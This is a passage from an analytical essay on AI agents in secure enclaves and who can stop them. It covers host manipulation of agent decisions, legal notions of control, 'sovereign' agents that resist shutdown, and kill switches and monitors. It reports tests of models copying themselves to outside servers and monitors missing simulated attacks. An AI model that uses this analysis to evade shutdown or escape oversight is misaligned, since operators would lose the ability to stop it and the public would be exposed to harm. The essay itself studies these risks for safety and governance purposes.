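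**Fixing the randomness** means the agent computes its random numbers from a secret key and the date, so every run on the same day uses the same numbers. The model has to run inside the enclave and give exactly repeatable answers, which is hard to guarantee with large language models. The agent's information also has to stay the same between runs. If the agent reads the news before deciding, the host can delay an article and get a different answer.

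**Counting the attempts** requires a counter outside the host's control, like those that protect against rollback. The agent increases the counter before each decision and includes the number in the signed payment. If today's payment is marked as attempt 14, the recipients have reason to ask why. An innocent fault could also cause repeated restarts, so a high number doesn't prove that the host was steering the agent. An agent that refused to try again after a restart would be harder to steer, but a single crash would then cancel the day's grant.

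An agent that uses an outside model service, as TEE_HEE did, leaves some evidence there. The service would receive 20 requests on a day when it normally gets one.

These defences leave the host with its veto, which can be enough to control the outcome if the rules set a default for when the agent does nothing. If unspent money goes to project C at midnight, a host that favours C only has to freeze the agent until then. An agent that tries a different project whenever a payment fails has the same weakness, because the host can block its payments until it tries C. Keeping the unspent money for the next day would be safer, because nobody would gain from a missed decision.

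### What the law counts as control

US financial regulation distinguishes a veto from control. In 2019 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that polices money laundering, issued guidance on companies that act as intermediaries between people and their cryptocurrency. One of its criteria is whether the company has "total independent control" over the money. A company that keeps its customers' keys has this control, even if its contract allows it to move the money only on their instructions. A company that holds one of the two keys needed for a payment does not, because it can refuse to sign but can't pay anybody by itself.

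The payment agent's host resembles the company with one key, so it would not have total independent control. But FinCEN's test only helps decide which companies must follow the rules for money transmitters, not who is responsible for what an agent does.

Allen and colleagues think that agents will make this question harder. US financial rules apply mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent that pays other agents from its own wallet may never use such an exchange. They also discuss the prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. The legal argument in those cases is more about whether somebody ran the service as a business than about who first wrote the code. This resembles the view of the developer who told Hu and colleagues that a team was responsible for its agent because it controlled the agent's "liveliness".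 But if an agent sets up and runs a service by itself, it's unclear who the operator is.

European law gives more weight to the power to stop a system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people assigned to oversee such a system must, as appropriate, be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse its decisions.

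A host's power to stop an enclave falls well short of control over the agent. The host can't monitor the agent's reasoning or reverse its payments, and is whoever happens to run the server rather than someone chosen to oversee the agent. Cutting the power may also leave the agent in an unsafe state, since it could make the wallet's money unrecoverable or stop the agent after it has made only one of two payments that belong together.

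Under a recital, one of the Act's explanatory passages, high-risk systems should also, where appropriate, have built-in limits they can't override and respond to their human operator, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An agent in an enclave could meet both requirements. Its makers could include a stop command for named overseers, and anyone could check for it through attestation. But this would give those overseers the kind of power that makers of such agents usually want to rule out. The rules cover only high-risk systems, which probably don't include an agent that makes one small payment a day.

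### Agents that several parties could stop together

Hu and Rong, two of the researchers behind the interviews with builders, later developed a theory of what makes an agent hard to stop. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), they start by asking "who can decisively intervene when something must stop, change, or be ended", and they call the ability to do so override power. An ordinary cloud provider has this power because it can shut down the virtual machine. They call an agent sovereign when, in practice, no single party can end it.

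In this deliberately narrow sense, a sovereign agent is one that is hard to get rid of. It does not have the right to rule that a sovereign state claims. Hu and Rong also treat sovereignty as a feature of the agent's surroundings, so the same program could be sovereign on a network of independent machines but not on a rented server.

Hu and Rong describe a spectrum of "infrastructural hardness", meaning how well the underlying systems resist intervention or collapse. An agent scores higher if many machines in different places run it, it alone holds its keys, no single party can change its code or rules, and it has the money to keep going. Hu and Rong apply this to six layers, from the cables that carry the agent's messages up to its own software. They write that the agent gains protection from every layer but remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. Strength in one layer therefore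 can't make up for weakness in another. For example, an agent with copies on 50 hosts is still easy to stop if all 50 need the same key service.

Hu and Rong's own examples don't always follow this principle. They put SPORE.FUN near the top of the spectrum and say that not even its developers can terminate its agents. But those agents run on Phala's cloud, where customers deal with a single company, and the experiment has a rule for shutting down agents whose tokens lose value. Hu and Rong rank Truth Terminal, an AI with a popular social media account, lower because X could suspend that account, but SPORE.FUN's agents have social media accounts too.

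An agent that several parties could stop together, but none could stop alone, is a harder case for the theory. If three independent hosts each run a copy of the payment agent, none of them can end it alone, so it is sovereign under Hu and Rong's definition. Yet the three hosts could agree to end it that same afternoon. An agent with 3,000 hosts would be sovereign in the same sense, though its shutdown would be far harder to arrange.

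The spectrum can express this difference, but Hu and Rong don't provide a way to measure it. One rough measure is the smallest number of parties that could stop the agent by refusing to serve it. The table applies this measure to a better-protected agent.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | Refusals needed to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Five independent hosts, each running a copy | 5 |
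| Its key after a restart | Five holders of key shares, any three of whom can restore it | 3 |
| A language model | Two services, either of which is enough | 2 |
| Money to spend | The issuer of one digital currency | 1 |

The row that needs the fewest refusals determines how hard the agent is to stop, so a single refusal could be enough here. The last row is realistic because agents often use stablecoins, digital currencies that keep a fixed value in dollars. Allen and colleagues note that the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze stablecoins and do so when sanctions require it. An agent could keep some of its money in another currency, in which case two refusals would be needed. Costanza, a 2026 agent described as impossible to turn off, also has dependencies, as its author admits.

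In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) invent a technical standard, dated 2035, for agents that outlive their owners. They write that an agent on a blockchain can't die but can go bankrupt, and that anyone who tops up its wallet can revive it. They expect people to try to control such agents through the services around them. Currency issuers would freeze the agents' money, and websites and data suppliers would refuse to deal with them. The paper is speculative design, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. A later donation also couldn't revive an agent on a rented server if its key had been lost with the machine.

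Counting refusals also has a weakness, because if all five hosts are in the same country, one court could order them all to end their copies. Hu and Rong argue that legal orders lose their force when no identifiable party is able to comply, but here each host can easily comply for its own machine. They accept that coordinated action might achieve what no single party can, and that an agent's need for money gives others some leverage. So an agent can be sovereign by their definition even if a government could stop it by sending an order to each of the five hosts.

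### The host as a public safeguard

The host's power to stop an agent is a risk to people who rely on the agent, but it could protect people whom the agent might harm. Allen and colleagues warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which somebody might release on purpose or which might escape from a service and copy themselves. On an ordinary platform, the operator can suspend an agent that misbehaves and sometimes reverse its payments. In a decentralized system, nobody may be able to do this, and a bad reputation comes too late to prevent the first harm.

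Hosts can also refuse to take an agent. The survey cites tests in which AI models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers but not all of them, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Models have improved quickly, so these checks may not stop them for long. Qu and colleagues suggest similar precautions, such as watching for programs that rent servers in unusual patterns and requiring a human to take part in sensitive steps. They expect control by cloud providers and governments to make self-sustaining agents rarer but not to eliminate them.

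Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes shutdown as a possible last line of defence. It points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but that the strongest AI systems run across many machines and have no single plug to pull. AI companies are therefore building other controls:

- At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
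- MuleSoft, which belongs to Salesforce, sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. An operator can use it against one request, one agent or a whole company account.

When an agent runs in an enclave on somebody else's server, the server's operator can't read its reasoning, and nobody can withdraw a wallet key that the agent generated for itself. Other people can still block the agent's accounts with outside services.

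The main objection to relying on hosts is that they can't see what they are stopping. Hu and Rong ask how a machine's owner can be accountable for a program whose behaviour the enclave hides. Even monitors with a full view miss many attacks. Axios reports that in a test by Anthropic, automated monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

A host that judges its guests by their traffic would also stop many harmless ones. Suppose one guest in 1,000 is dangerous, and the host's test catches 90% of dangerous guests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 1,000 guests, the test would flag about 11, of which about ten would be harmless. Ending all 11 machines could destroy the data of those ten customers.

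Hosts sometimes have better evidence than traffic. Victims can complain, and an agent's posts and payments are often public. A host can also require customers to publish their code and prove through attestation that they are running it. For customers who want to keep their code secret, Allen and colleagues describe a way for a language model in an enclave to inspect the code and sign a score tied to the program's fingerprint. The host would learn the score without seeing the code. The survey leaves open how well this would work against code written to fool the model. A program that passes inspection can also behave badly later, because an AI agent's actions depend on the instructions and information it receives.

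The host can limit the harm from its mistakes by freezing a suspicious guest before considering whether to shut it down. An innocent agent would then lose a few hours' work but keep its wallet. Freezing one guest still wouldn't stop a harmful agent with copies on other hosts.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, could also stop those copies. As Axios describes it, AI chips would work only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would cut off an agent's computing power wherever it ran. The chips would need protection against tampering, and the countries with access to them would have to agree to use the system. The system would also let whoever issued the licences shut down harmless agents on every host at once.
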